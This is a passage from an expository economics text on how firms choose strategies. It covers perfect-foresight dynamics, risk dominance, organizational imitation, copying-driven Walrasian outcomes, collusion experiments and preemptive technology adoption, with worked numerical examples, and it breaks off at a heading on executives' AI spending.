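Principals in this game meet at random, so A's advantage rises linearly with its share. A principal can therefore compare the average directly with *p* and should switch if the average is higher.

The ratio *d*/*r* measures friction, which is high if principals are impatient or rarely get to revise. If they discount at 10 percent a year and revise every two years on average, *d*/*r* is 0.2. The first switcher then faces an average share of 0.45, which is above 0.4, so switching is worthwhile. Those who revise later have even more reason to switch, because more principals already follow A. The expectation comes true, and A passes 40 percent after about a year.

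If they revise only every ten years, *d*/*r* is 1 and the average is 0.33. The first to switch would lose, so the move never starts. The threshold is a *d*/*r* of 0.5, which at this discount rate means revising every five years.

The move is easier when some of the population already follows A. At a friction of 1, forward-looking principals can complete it if 10 percent already do, whereas shortsighted ones need 40 percent. The same calculation gives the range of 10 to 90 percent in Banerjee and Wang's model of automation, where *p* is 0.5 and the friction is 0.25.

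Expectations cannot move the population back from A to B, because the first principal to leave A would face an average B-share of 1/(2 + *d*/*r*). That share is always below one half, which is less than the 60 percent required for B.

The population may still stay at B. If everyone expects B to last, nobody switches, and that forecast is correct too. Matsui and Matsuyama show that, with low enough friction, a change in expectations can move the population from B to A but not back.

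### Risk dominance and restraint

The direction of the move depends on whether *p* is below one half. If it is, A is the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to follow A or B. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called such a strategy risk-dominant in 1988. One half is the dividing line because, as friction approaches zero, the first switcher gives equal weight to every share of A from zero to 100 percent.

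Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by guessing wrong about the others. It doesn't depend on which outcome is better for everyone. Suppose owners can either hold back or compete, with these payoffs to the owner:

| | Rival holds back | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Owner competes | 8 | 6 |

Owners all do best if everyone holds back. But an owner who holds back while her rival competes earns nothing, so holding back pays only if at least 75 percent of the others do it. Competing pays if at least 25 percent of the others compete, which makes it risk-dominant. Shortsighted owners who start out holding back will keep doing so and earn 10. Forward-looking owners who start the same way can end up with 6. If each expects the rest to start competing and friction is below 2, the first to compete faces an average share of competitors above 25 percent,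 so they all switch.

Suppose an owner who holds back against a competing rival gets 5 instead of 0, perhaps because loyal clients stay with her. Holding back is now the better choice if more than a third of the others do it, so it is risk-dominant. A population that starts out competing can move to restraint if friction is no higher than 1, and no forecast can move it back. Shared restraint is worth 10 and shared competition 6 in both games, but foresight works in opposite directions because the payoff to an owner who holds back alone is different. A law or agreement that protected such owners could therefore turn expectations in favor of restraint, even if it didn't make shared restraint more rewarding.

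*Fast Equilibrium Selection* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) addresses the problem that a population may expect nothing to change. In its model, payoffs vary at random, and either strategy may someday become the better one whatever others do. Players who think this will soon be true of one strategy switch to it in advance. Others who expect them to switch do so a little earlier, and this reasoning continues backward until only one forecast remains possible. Patient players then choose whichever strategy is risk-dominant at the time. If players are impatient, history still matters, because the rest have to follow if enough players begin with one strategy.

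Players who look ahead can reach the risk-dominant outcome, and shortsighted players who occasionally make random mistakes also spend most of their time there in the long run.

### Larger games and cycles

In 1999, Hofbauer and Sorger extended the result to games that have a potential, a single quantity that rises whenever a player makes a switch that benefits her. At low discount rates, a forward-looking population can reach the highest point of the potential from any starting point, and it will not leave once it is near. If players who meet always receive equal payoffs, the potential rises and falls with the average payoff, so foresight can lead to the outcome that is best for everyone. In the restraint games above, the potential reflects only what players gain by switching, and its highest point can be the outcome where everyone earns 6.

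Oyama (2002), in *p-Dominance and Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, studies games with many strategies. Low friction favors a strategy that is the best reply whenever more than a share *p* of the other players follow it, provided *p* is below one half.

Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, study games in which each player wants to do more as others do more. Technology adoption and bank runs often have this structure. For such games with a suitable potential function, they identify one outcome that a population can reach from any starting point and will not leave. But in their three-player example, where the players have to agree unanimously, the population can reach either of two outcomes from any starting point, even when friction is low, so foresight alone doesn't determine where the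 players will settle.

Some populations never settle on a stable mix of strategies. Szabó and Fáth describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 0.55 and a loss scores −1. Under best response, players keep switching to whatever beats the currently popular strategy, and the population enters a permanent cycle called the Shapley triangle. Their equations imply that at each corner of the triangle the three strategies have shares of about 54, 30 and 16 percent. If players revise their strategies every two years on average, a full cycle takes about 3.6 years.

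Replicator dynamics has no such cycle in this game, but it doesn't reach equilibrium either. The population spirals away from equal shares, and each strategy in turn nearly takes over, for longer and longer periods. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) identifies other games with cycles that attract populations under both dynamics.

*Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) describes a more extreme case with four strategies, where only the fourth is part of an equilibrium. Unless the fourth is a best response at the start, players who switch to best responses abandon it and cycle among the other three forever. So quick adaptation need not produce convergence. Less accurate responses can sometimes produce it, as in Szabó and Fáth's game, where the cycle disappears and the population settles at equal shares of each strategy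 if players choose inferior strategies often enough.

### Mistaken forecasts

Perfect foresight requires everyone to predict correctly, and therefore to expect the same thing. In the coordination game where A is the better choice only if at least 40 percent choose it, suppose only a quarter of principals expect a move to A. A's share then cannot pass 25 percent, and those who switched because they expected the move are worse off than if they had stayed.

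Matsui and Oyama allow for some errors of this kind. Each player in their model responds sensibly to a future that other sensible players' choices could produce, but players may expect different futures, and all of them may be wrong. These errors change little in coordination games. Oyama and colleagues study games where players want to do more as others do more. They show that if a population with perfect foresight can reach an outcome from any starting point and will not leave it, that outcome is also the only one the population will not leave when its forecasts may be wrong in this way.

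Forecasting errors matter more if it pays to be in the minority. In one of Matsui and Oyama's games, a player earns 1 for choosing differently from the person she meets and 0 for choosing the same. With perfect foresight, a population split evenly between A and B stays that way. With mistaken forecasts and a friction of 1, the share choosing A can drift anywhere between about 27 and 73 percent. For example, players who keep expecting many others to switch to A keep choosing B, which prevents the switch they expect.

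Forecasting errors can help a population escape a bad outcome. Another of their games has one state in which everyone earns 0.5 on average and another in which everyone earns 1. For some levels of friction, a population with perfect foresight stays in the poorer state, but mistaken forecasts can shift it far enough from that state that moving to the better one becomes worthwhile.

The principals in these models still know the payoffs exactly, so none of the models covers the different mistake an owner makes when she overestimates how much automation will save her.

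### Players who can influence one another

In a very large population, no single player's choice affects anyone else's, so a player can use foresight only to prepare for what is coming. A player who has few rivals, or who has power over someone, can also use foresight to change what those others do.

Perry and Gavrilets (2020), in *Foresight in a Game of Leadership*, study a leader and a subordinate. The subordinate can produce something that benefits both of them, but it costs him more than his share is worth. The leader can pay to inspect him, and if she catches him shirking she pays again to punish him. Suppose the product is worth 10, which they split evenly, and producing it costs the subordinate 6. An inspection costs the leader 1. Punishment costs her another 2 and costs him 3. The subordinate's payoff comes first:

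| | Leader inspects | Leader does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate produces | −1, 4 | −1, 5 |
| Subordinate shirks | −3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The subordinate would produce if he expected an inspection. But the leader always saves money by not inspecting, so she doesn't inspect and he doesn't produce. Economists call it a first-order free-rider problem when people leave the work to others, and a second-order one when they leave the enforcement undone.

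Perry and Gavrilets then give the leader limited foresight. She puts a weight *ω* on the next round and 1 − *ω* on this one, and she predicts how the subordinate will respond to what she does now. If he is already producing, inspecting lowers her payoff by 1 this round and raises it by 5 in the next, so she inspects if *ω* is above 1/6. If he is shirking, inspecting and punishing him lowers her payoff this round by 3, so *ω* has to be above 3/8. Between 1/6 and 3/8, the game has two equilibria, one in which she inspects and he produces, and one in which she does nothing and he shirks. Above 3/8, only the equilibrium with inspection and production remains.

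Several other ways of reasoning fail to make inspection worthwhile to the leader in this game. She could assume that the subordinate thinks one step less than she does, estimate his habits from his past behavior, or repeat whatever has worked before. These fail because they leave out how he will react to inspection.

Imitation can still lead leaders to inspect if subordinates respond to what their leader did last time. In the example, a leader who keeps inspecting earns 4 and one who never inspects earns 0, so other leaders copy the one who inspects. When subordinates also learned by imitation, leaders and subordinates both ended up doing nothing.

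Foresight here benefits the person with power, raising the leader's payoff from 0 to 4 while the subordinate's falls from 0 to −1. Perry, Shrestha, Vose and colleagues (2018) had earlier found similar results in simulations of larger groups, in *Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight*. Foresight let groups overcome both free-rider problems but did not always raise their payoffs. The more powerful members specialized in punishing, and the weaker ones did most of the work.

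Both papers assume foresight from the start. Perry and Gavrilets say that researchers still need to find out whether it would evolve in a population that lacked it. They leave out players who remember and reward past behavior, the main subject of the theory of repeated games. They also assume that a leader is already in place, but rival firms and states often have nobody above them who can punish them.

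Foresight can sustain cooperation in a group without a leader if members expect others to react to what they do. *Diversity and Collective Action*, a 1993 paper, models people who consider how their contributions will affect what others do later. In the model, groups can cooperate for a long time and then suddenly stop, or suddenly start cooperating after a long period of free riding. A long period of cooperation in such a group is therefore weak evidence that the cooperation will continue.

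Matsui and Oyama also describe a 1995 model by Roger Lagunoff and Matsui in which a limited number of people get random chances to decide whether to provide a public good. Under certain conditions, cooperation is the only possible outcome.

The argument for risk dominance also changes when there are only a few players. In Matsui and Matsuyama's model, the first switcher takes the population's path as given and chooses the strategy that does better along it. A firm with a third of the market can influence the path, so it can also consider which path it prefers. In the first restraint game, where shared restraint yields 10 and shared competition yields 6, such a firm might hold back at a loss for a few years to get the others to do the same. The risk is that its rivals might prefer to exploit it for as long as it holds back.

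### Unequal growth

Best-response and perfect-foresight models give every principal the same fixed weight. Real firms and states that follow a growth-maximizing strategy become larger, so selection continues to favor that strategy while others adapt. This makes little difference if the fast growers are also willing to change strategy. When owners reconsider every two years and choose restraint, the growth-maximizing strategy loses share faster than an extra 5 percent of growth a year can restore it.

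Owners who never revise their strategy are a greater threat to restraint. If 1 percent of firms in the first restraint game, by size, compete whatever the others do, they may get less of what they want than firms that hold back, but they reinvest more and grow 5 percent a year faster. After about 70 years they make up 25 percent of the market, and then even shortsighted owners abandon restraint. Forward-looking owners could abandon it sooner. If they discount at 10 percent and revise only every 30 years, friction is 3, too high for expectations alone to end restraint at the start. But once the committed competitors reach about 6 percent of the market, after roughly 38 years, an owner who expects the others to start competing does better by joining them.

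## Copying successful organizations under uncertainty

In most of those models, owners know how much profit each strategy earns, but real owners often don't, especially when a technology is new. Many of them copy successful firms instead, as Alchian expected. They may, however, copy a practice that never helped anyone, or one that gives a single firm an advantage but ruins the market once every firm adopts it.

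### Why organizations grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field come to resemble one another. Competition could do this by eliminating the ones that differ. DiMaggio and Powell thought that the state and the professions had become more important, and they saw a paradox in the result: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them." They described three processes:

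- Coercive isomorphism. An organization changes because a government, a parent company or a large customer that it depends on demands it.
- Normative isomorphism. Managers who trained at similar schools and belong to the same professional associations take the same ideas of good practice to every employer.
- Mimetic isomorphism. Managers who are unsure what works copy organizations that seem successful.

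The accountant might automate because her biggest client insists on it, because her professional association recommends it, or because the most admired firm in the region has done it. Someone who saw only her new software could not tell which reason she had.

A practice can spread through any of these processes without improving anyone's work. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions, as large companies had done. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services, but they adopted it because it would impress the businesses they dealt with. If sponsors give more money to a station that looks well run, the station gains from the change even if its programs are no better. Other stations then have a reason to copy the structure, and it can spread through the field.

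DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy others more when their goals are ambiguous or their technology is poorly understood. Managers in those conditions are also least able to tell whether the organization they admire succeeded because of the practice they copy or in spite of it.

### What firms copy

Heather Haveman (1993), in *Follow the Leader*, tested whether savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialized in home mortgages, were more likely to enter a new market if similar lenders, or successful ones, were already there. She also expected the rate of entry to rise and then fall as a market filled up, because the first entrants make a market look respectable and later ones crowd it. She found that lenders followed large and profitable associations into new markets, but found only limited evidence that they followed lenders of their own size.

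Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competition or Imitation*, criticize researchers for having treated similar behavior among organizations as evidence of imitation for decades, and cite Haveman's study as an example. Similar moves can have other causes. In 1980 and 1982, Congress let savings and loans make kinds of loans that had been off limits, and two lenders that began making them soon afterward may both have been responding to the law. The change in the law doesn't easily explain why lenders followed large and profitable associations in particular, but those associations may have been the first to spot good markets, which the others then found for themselves.

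The same difficulty arises in showing that firms adopt AI because their peers did. A fall in the price of AI reaches every firm at about the same time, so firms would adopt it together even if none of them watched the others.

Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, distinguished three kinds of copying by studying how companies chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A buyer might choose the bank that most other buyers use (frequency imitation), the bank used by companies with a particular feature, such as size or success (trait imitation), or a bank whose past clients did well (outcome imitation). According to a Stanford University news release, they measured how well clients did by the premiums in each bank's deals. The premium is the amount a buyer pays above the target company's market price, so buyers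 want it to be low.

All three kinds of copying occurred, each independently of the others. But buyers responded to outcomes only when these were highly salient, and an ordinary difference in premiums wasn't enough to sustain outcome imitation. Uncertainty consistently increased frequency imitation but increased only some forms of the other two. So when buyers were less certain, they relied more on how many others had made a choice, which is poor evidence of whether the choice worked if those others were copying too.

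### How copying can spread the worse choice

A small calculation shows how poor that evidence can be. Suppose many owners choose, one after another, between two accounting systems. One system is better, but at the start nobody knows which. Each owner runs a private trial that picks out the better system 60 percent of the time. She can see which system earlier owners chose, but not their trial results or how well the system worked for them.

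The first owner chooses the system her trial favored. The second does the same, since at worst her trial and the first owner's choice cancel out. If the first two chose the same system, the third should choose it as well, even if her own trial favored the other, because two trials outweigh one. Later owners therefore can't infer her trial's result from her choice, so the fourth owner and everyone after her are in the same position as the third. If the first two choose different systems, the process starts again with the next pair.

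The whole line ends up with the worse system if the first pair to agree were both wrong. The probability of this is

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31.

If 101 owners pooled their trials and followed the majority, they would choose the worse system only about 2 percent of the time. Each owner in the line reasons correctly from what she can see, but nearly all of their trials go unused.

Such a fad is fragile because it rests on two trials, however many owners have joined it. If a few of them published their results, later owners could discover the mistake. Copying is still risky when results are visible, because a strategy can earn a firm more than its rivals while lowering everyone's profit.

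### Copying the top earner

Suppose three firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output *Q*, and each unit costs 10 to make, so each unit earns a margin of 90 − *Q*. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other two produce, each makes 22.5 units and earns 506. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium after Augustin Cournot, who analyzed such markets in the 1830s. If all three firms cut output to 15 units each, they would maximize their combined profit, and each would earn 675.

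Suppose one firm at the Cournot equilibrium raises its output from 22.5 units to 25. Total output rises to 70 and the margin falls from 22.5 to 20. The firm earns 500, less than before, while its rivals still make 22.5 units each and now earn 450 each. An owner who understood the market would go back to 22.5 units, but one who knows only what each firm produced and earned sees that the largest firm did best and copies it. When all three firms make 25 units, they earn 375 each.

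The same thing happens again at 25. Every firm earns the same margin per unit, so the one with the most units earns the most for as long as the margin is positive:

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | One firm tries | It earns | Each rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 675 | 22.5 | 844 | 563 |
| 22.5 | 32.5 | 506 | 25 | 500 | 450 |
| 25 | 25 | 375 | 28 | 336 | 300 |
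| 28 | 16 | 168 | 30 | 120 | 112 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 33 | −99 | −90 |

Output stops rising at 30 units per firm, where the price equals the cost of a unit. A firm that produces more than that loses more than its rivals, so nobody copies it. Nobody copies a firm that produces less, either. If one firm cuts its output from 30 to 15, its profit rises from 0 to 225, but each rival's profit rises to 450. The firm that cut its output now earns the least. If it copies the top earners, it goes back to 30 and every firm's profit returns to 0.

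Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved that this is the only long-run outcome when a fixed number of firms tend to copy success and occasionally experiment. Economists call this outcome Walrasian, after Léon Walras, because each firm produces as if its own output had no effect on the price. The proof works because a single experiment can be enough to move firms from any other shared output to the Walrasian one, but no single experiment can undo that move. For example, if one firm at the joint optimum of 15 units tries 30, it earns 900 while its rivals earn 450 each, and once they copy it, every firm's profit is zero.

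The copiers end up where firms in perfect competition would be, although there are only three of them. They go past the outcome that self-interest would produce because they look at who is ahead instead of asking what would raise their own profit. In replicator dynamics, too, a strategy that beats the average gains share even if it makes everyone poorer. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other contests, including those over a shared resource. For example, the fishing crew with the biggest catch may earn the most even as the stock collapses, and a crew that copies it will speed up the collapse.

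The theorem assumes identical firms. Suppose one of the three pays 10 less in rent. All three are producing 30 units when this firm cuts its output to 29. The margin rises to 1 per unit, so the firm earns 29 from sales while each rival earns 30, but its lower rent leaves it 9 ahead. The others copy its output because they wrongly credit its success to producing less. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that slight cost differences are enough to overturn Vega Redondo's result in theory. In their laboratory markets, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

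### Who copies whom

Whether a market reaches zero profit depends heavily on which firms the owners watch. In a hypothetical group of towns, each with three firms at the Cournot equilibrium, every firm earns 506. If a firm in one town raises its output to 25, it earns 500 and its local rivals earn 450 each, so they want to copy it. Firms in the other towns still earn 506 and see nothing worth copying. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) proved in *Imitation* that, under a wide range of copying rules, firms end up at the zero-profit Walrasian outcome if they copy their own rivals and at the Cournot equilibrium if they copy their counterparts in other markets.

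Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in 1999 by changing what players saw in four-firm markets that lasted 40 rounds. Total output would be about 79 units at the Cournot equilibrium and 99 at the Walrasian outcome. After the first five rounds, it averaged 84 units when players knew the demand and costs but saw only their rivals' combined output. It averaged 91 when they could also see each rival's output and profit, and 105 when they saw each rival's results without knowing the demand or costs. Seeing more of their rivals' success made players more competitive, as did knowing less about the market.

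Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler then varied whom players could observe. Their 162 subjects played 60 rounds in markets of three, and the computer reshuffled the markets every round. Each player had one of three roles and chose one of five actions, which stood for different levels of output. Players knew only that their earnings depended on their own choice and the other two players' choices. Each would earn 1,200 points a round at the joint optimum, 900 at the Cournot equilibrium and nothing at the Walrasian outcome. The researchers also simulated players who copied the best action they saw 80 percent of the time and chose at random otherwise. Average profits over the last 30 rounds were:

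| Players could see | Simulated copiers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the same role in other markets | 855 | 805 |
| Both groups | 591 | 691 |
| Their own rivals | 205 | 605 |

The order matched the theory's prediction, but people who watched their rivals competed far less fiercely than the simulated copiers. In a third of their decisions, these players switched to an action that none of their rivals had just used, rather than copying one. About one player in ten imitated almost exclusively, either copying the best action or repeating their own in more than 80 percent of rounds. Some players said afterward that copying was a deliberate policy.

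Players copied more when the top earner was further ahead. Among players who changed their action after watching their rivals, each extra 100 points in the gap between the top earner's profit and their own raised the chance of switching to the top earner's action by about 5.5 percentage points. Among those who changed their action after watching other markets, the increase was 2.5 percentage points. The larger effect for rivals is odd, because players had not been told that their rivals faced the same payoffs, so someone in their own role in another market was the safer model. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that evolution may have primed people to copy those they compete with for resources, since copying them prevents falling behind, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

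### When copying spreads restraint

Sixty rounds may be too few to show the long-run effects of copying. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 students play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in markets of two or three firms, with new partners every 400 rounds. Players could see everyone's output and profit but did not know how the two were related. For the first 50 rounds, they behaved much like players in earlier experiments, and output was well above the Cournot level. Output then fell to that level and continued to fall below it.

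| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at the Walrasian outcome | 10 | 10 |
| Median profit, first 50 rounds | 24 | 17 |
| Profit at the Cournot equilibrium | 40 | 23 |
| Median profit, last 400 rounds | 69 | 27 |
| Profit at the joint optimum | 69 | 49 |

According to Friedman and colleagues, the players changed how they copied one another. Early on they moved toward the output of the top earner. Later they moved toward the average output of the others, whatever it earned, and tended to continue any change that had raised their own profit and reverse any that had lowered it. They had not worked out the market, and even with money at stake, few could say afterward what the best reply to the Cournot output was.

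Matching differs from copying the top earner because it makes others' output depend on one's own. In the three-firm example, suppose everyone makes 30 units and one firm cuts back to 25. If the others match it, all three earn 375 instead of nothing, and they have a reason to continue down to 15. A firm at 15 that jumps to 30 earns 900 for one round, but its profit falls to zero once the others match the jump. Players could therefore punish a rival that raised its output, and forgive one that lowered it again, without understanding best replies. In some markets a single player started the process by cutting output alone, which showed the others that higher profits were possible.

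This kind of restraint benefits the firms but hurts their customers. In the example, customers pay 55 when each firm makes 15 units and 10 when each makes 30.

Collusion also seems to depend on having very few firms. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) repeated the 1,200-round experiment with markets of two and four firms and kept the same players together, which should have made restraint easier. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained the joint optimum, and the other three settled near the Cournot equilibrium. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently collusive. One came close around the 800th round and then returned to the Cournot level, while three stayed near the Walrasian outcome. Over the last 400 rounds, the four-firm markets produced about 89 units on average, compared with 79 at the Cournot equilibrium and 99 at the Walrasian outcome.

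Six markets of each size are too few to show exactly where restraint stops being possible, but the way players match each other may explain why the number of firms matters. In a market of two, a player who matches her rival copies any change in full, while in a market of four, a player who matches the average of the other three moves only a third as far when one of them changes. In the larger market, each rival therefore cuts output by less in the next round after one firm cuts, and raises it by less to punish a firm that expands.

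## Adopting a technology early because rivals are expected to

An owner who copies others waits until one of them has succeeded. If she expects a rival to take her clients with a new technology, she may adopt it first, before anyone has shown that it is profitable. Economists call this preemption, which means acting earlier than would otherwise be most profitable in order to act before a rival. Preemption can leave all the firms poorer even when it is the right choice for each of them.

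### How a race starts

Reinganum, in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), considered two identical firms deciding when to adopt a new cost-cutting technology. Each firm can save money on adoption by waiting, but whichever adopts first takes business from the other.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year with the old technology. If only one adopts the new technology, it earns 16 and the other earns 8. If both adopt, each earns 11. Adoption costs 100 today, the cost falls at a continuous rate of 15 percent a year, and owners discount the future at 5 percent.

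The first adopter gains 6 a year. Each year of delay costs her 6 but saves her about a fifth of the adoption cost, because the price falls and she earns interest on the money she hasn't yet spent. She should therefore wait until the cost falls to 30, which takes ln(100/30)/0.15, or 8.0 years. The second adopter gains only 3 a year, by going from 8 to 11, and should wait until the cost falls to 15, in year 12.6.

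The firms in Reinganum's model commit to their adoption dates at the start, so one adopts in year 8.0 and the other in year 12.6. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and react. The firm that would have adopted second can then do better by adopting just before year 8. Its rival foresees this and prefers to adopt slightly earlier still, and the same reasoning keeps moving the first adoption earlier until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

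To find that date, compare the two positions. Until year 12.6 the leader earns 8 a year more than the follower, and after that they earn the same. Leading is therefore better as long as 8 a year from now until year 12.6 is worth more than the extra cost of adopting now. In the example, the two are equal in year 1.9:

| | Firms commit to dates | Firms can react |
|---|---|---|
| First adoption | year 8.0 | year 1.9 |
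| Cost to the first adopter | 30 | 75 |
| Second adoption | year 12.6 | year 12.6 |
| Present value of the first adopter | 207 | 187 |
| Present value of the second adopter | 197 | 187 |

Each firm would have been worth 200 if nobody had invented the technology. The race therefore wipes out the leader's whole gain from the technology and leaves it worth less than 200. The follower loses from the race too, because it spends almost eleven years at a disadvantage instead of less than five. Customers may gain if the first adopter lowers its prices, and the technology's seller may gain by selling it at 75 instead of 30.

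Foresight causes this loss. If neither owner thought about the other, each would expect to gain 6 a year, adopt in year 8, and end up with a firm worth 193. When they anticipate each other, the first adoption comes six years earlier and each firm ends up worth about 6 less.

Firms can sometimes avoid the race without an enforced agreement. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms waiting and adopting late together is also an equilibrium. In the example, if both waited until year 20, when adoption costs 5, each would be worth 205.5. That plan fails because a firm that adopted alone in year 8 would be worth 207. If a lone adopter earned 15 a year instead of 16, adopting early would make it worth at most 204.7, so neither firm would want to abandon the plan. The race would still be possible, so the outcome would depend on what each owner expected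 the other to do.

The exact equality between leader and follower holds only in markets with two firms, and only if each firm knows what its rival can do. Hoppe's (2002) survey of this research, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes a model by Kenneth Hendricks in which firms are unsure whether their rivals can innovate. That uncertainty delays the first adoption and lets the firms keep some of the gain.

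### Incumbents with more to lose

The firms in these models start out equal, but an established firm has a stronger motive than a newcomer to move first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed this case in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year. If a newcomer patents a substitute, competition lowers prices, and the monopolist earns 50 and the newcomer 30. The patent is worth 30 a year to the newcomer but 50 to the monopolist, which would lose that much if the newcomer got it. The monopolist will therefore outbid the newcomer, and may do so even if it never intends to use the invention.

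The argument holds if two competitors together earn less than one monopolist and whoever spends more gets the patent. If research might fail, an incumbent has less reason to hurry, because success would partly replace profits it already earns. Some incumbents delay to protect their old products.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start in research can preempt all its rivals. This depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. If it cannot, it has little reason to stay in the race, since the leader can always keep ahead.

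### When it pays to wait

So far the owners have known what the technology is worth to them. Suppose instead that it costs 60 and is equally likely to be worth 160 or nothing. Adopting now gains an owner 20 on average. If she can find out within a year whether it works, she can wait and buy it only if it does. She then gains 100 half the time, so waiting is worth 50 on average, or about 45 after discounting at 10 percent.

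Waiting is the better choice here unless a rival gets ahead in the meantime. If the rival's head start would reduce the value of a working technology from 160 to less than 104, she should adopt now, even though there is a 50% chance that she will waste her 60. The choice depends on how much she would learn by waiting and how much of the market she would lose.

Firms can also learn from a rival's adoption. In Hoppe's own model, two firms both find out whether a technology works once one of them adopts it. If success is likely enough, they race to adopt first, which brings adoption forward until leading and following are worth the same. Below a critical probability of success, each firm would rather let the other take the risk, and the first adopter moves at the date that suits it best. A slightly lower chance of success can therefore leave both firms better off if it falls just below the critical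 value, because they stop wasting money on a race.

Several other conditions favor waiting. If product quality improves mainly through costly research, a later entrant can offer a better product. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube found that the race turns into a waiting game once research is expensive enough. If quality improves at no cost to the firms, they always race. According to *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms adding capacity in a growing market will invest together, at the socially best date, if demand is volatile enough.

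Firms adopt a technology sooner when they expect rivals to adopt it, but firms that are better at gathering information tend to adopt later because they expect to learn more by waiting. Hoppe cites a study of circuit-board manufacturers in which the more skilled and knowledgeable companies were less inclined to adopt a new assembly method early.

American steelmakers were slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance that dates from 1949. No large US producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for only 12 percent of the country's steel capacity in 1968, before reaching 80 percent by 1980. One explanation is that firms were waiting for the furnace to improve.

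Being first is also less rewarding than histories of successful pioneers suggest. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and included failed pioneers, which earlier researchers had left out. Almost half the pioneers had failed, and later entrants did better on average.

### Evidence that firms act on forecasts

A firm in a competitive market may adopt a technology early because it wants to win customers from rivals now, which economists call business stealing, and not because it anticipates what rivals will do. To identify preemption, researchers need to isolate how much earlier the firm adopts because it wants to act before a rival does.

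The example separates the effect of business stealing from that of preemption. A single owner of both firms would count one firm's lost customers against the other's gain, so she would adopt at only one firm, in year 10.7, and the pair would be worth 435. Separate owners who commit to dates adopt in years 8.0 and 12.6, and the pair is worth 404, so business stealing reduces their combined value by 31. If they can react to each other, the first adoption moves to year 1.9 and the pair is worth 375, so preemption reduces it by another 29.

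Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, similarly separated business stealing from preemption among American hospitals that bought MRI scanners. He used differences between hospitals in adoption dates, local competition and demand to estimate what a scanner cost and earned, and then simulated how hospitals would have behaved without each effect. Competition changed adoption dates and profits substantially. Business stealing caused most of the change, and preemption caused a small but significant part. These estimates depend on the model being right, because nobody recorded what the hospitals expected of one another.

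Business stealing can be wasteful even without foresight. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* estimates that letting medical institutions buy MRI scanners freely leaves Japan with too many of them, and that taxing purchases would make the country better off.

Preemption can have larger effects where firms are unsure how many rivals a market will hold. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* studies American drive-in movie theaters between 1945 and 1957. In a very small or very large market, potential entrants can tell roughly how many theaters will open, so opening early deters nobody. In a medium-sized market, an early theater might keep a rival out. The relationship between market size and early openings changed direction, as preemption predicts. If owners were responding only to demand, early openings should have become steadily more common as markets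 grew. The estimates imply that strategic motives raised the number of early theaters by as much as 50 percent in medium-sized markets but did not change the long-run number of theaters.

The clearest evidence that firms respond to a competitor who has not yet arrived is about prices, not technology. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) studied what large American airlines did when Southwest, a low-fare airline, was likely to enter one of their routes. For example, Southwest might already fly from Cleveland and then start flying from Washington Dulles, without yet offering flights between the two. Once it served both airports, it had an 18.5 percent chance of entering the route in any given quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one. Incumbents could therefore see that entry had become likely before Southwest competed with them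 on the route.

Goolsbee and Syverson found 704 such routes between 1993 and 2004 and compared fares with their level two to three years before Southwest served both airports:

| Stage | Incumbents' fares |
|---|---|
| Southwest starts serving the second airport | 17% lower |
| At least three quarters later, still not flying the route | 24% lower |
| Southwest has flown the route for at least three quarters | 29% lower |

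More than half of the eventual fare cut came before Southwest flew the route. Fares seem to have started falling about nine months before Southwest arrived at the route's second airport. Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead, and people in the industry could hear of its plans earlier.

The early fare cut was still 15 percent when Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for the same airlines' fares from those airports to cities that Southwest did not serve. This control helps rule out the possibility that falling costs at the airports both attracted Southwest and lowered fares. Incumbents also did not cut fares on similar routes from neighboring airports.

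The airlines' aim is less clear. On 223 other routes, Southwest began flying as soon as it reached the second airport, so incumbents could not realistically keep it out. Fares there did not fall significantly in advance, which suggests that elsewhere the airlines were trying to deter entry. However, the difference between the two groups was too imprecise to rule out equal cuts. The airlines might also have been trying to win their passengers' loyalty before Southwest arrived.

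### What executives say about spending on AI

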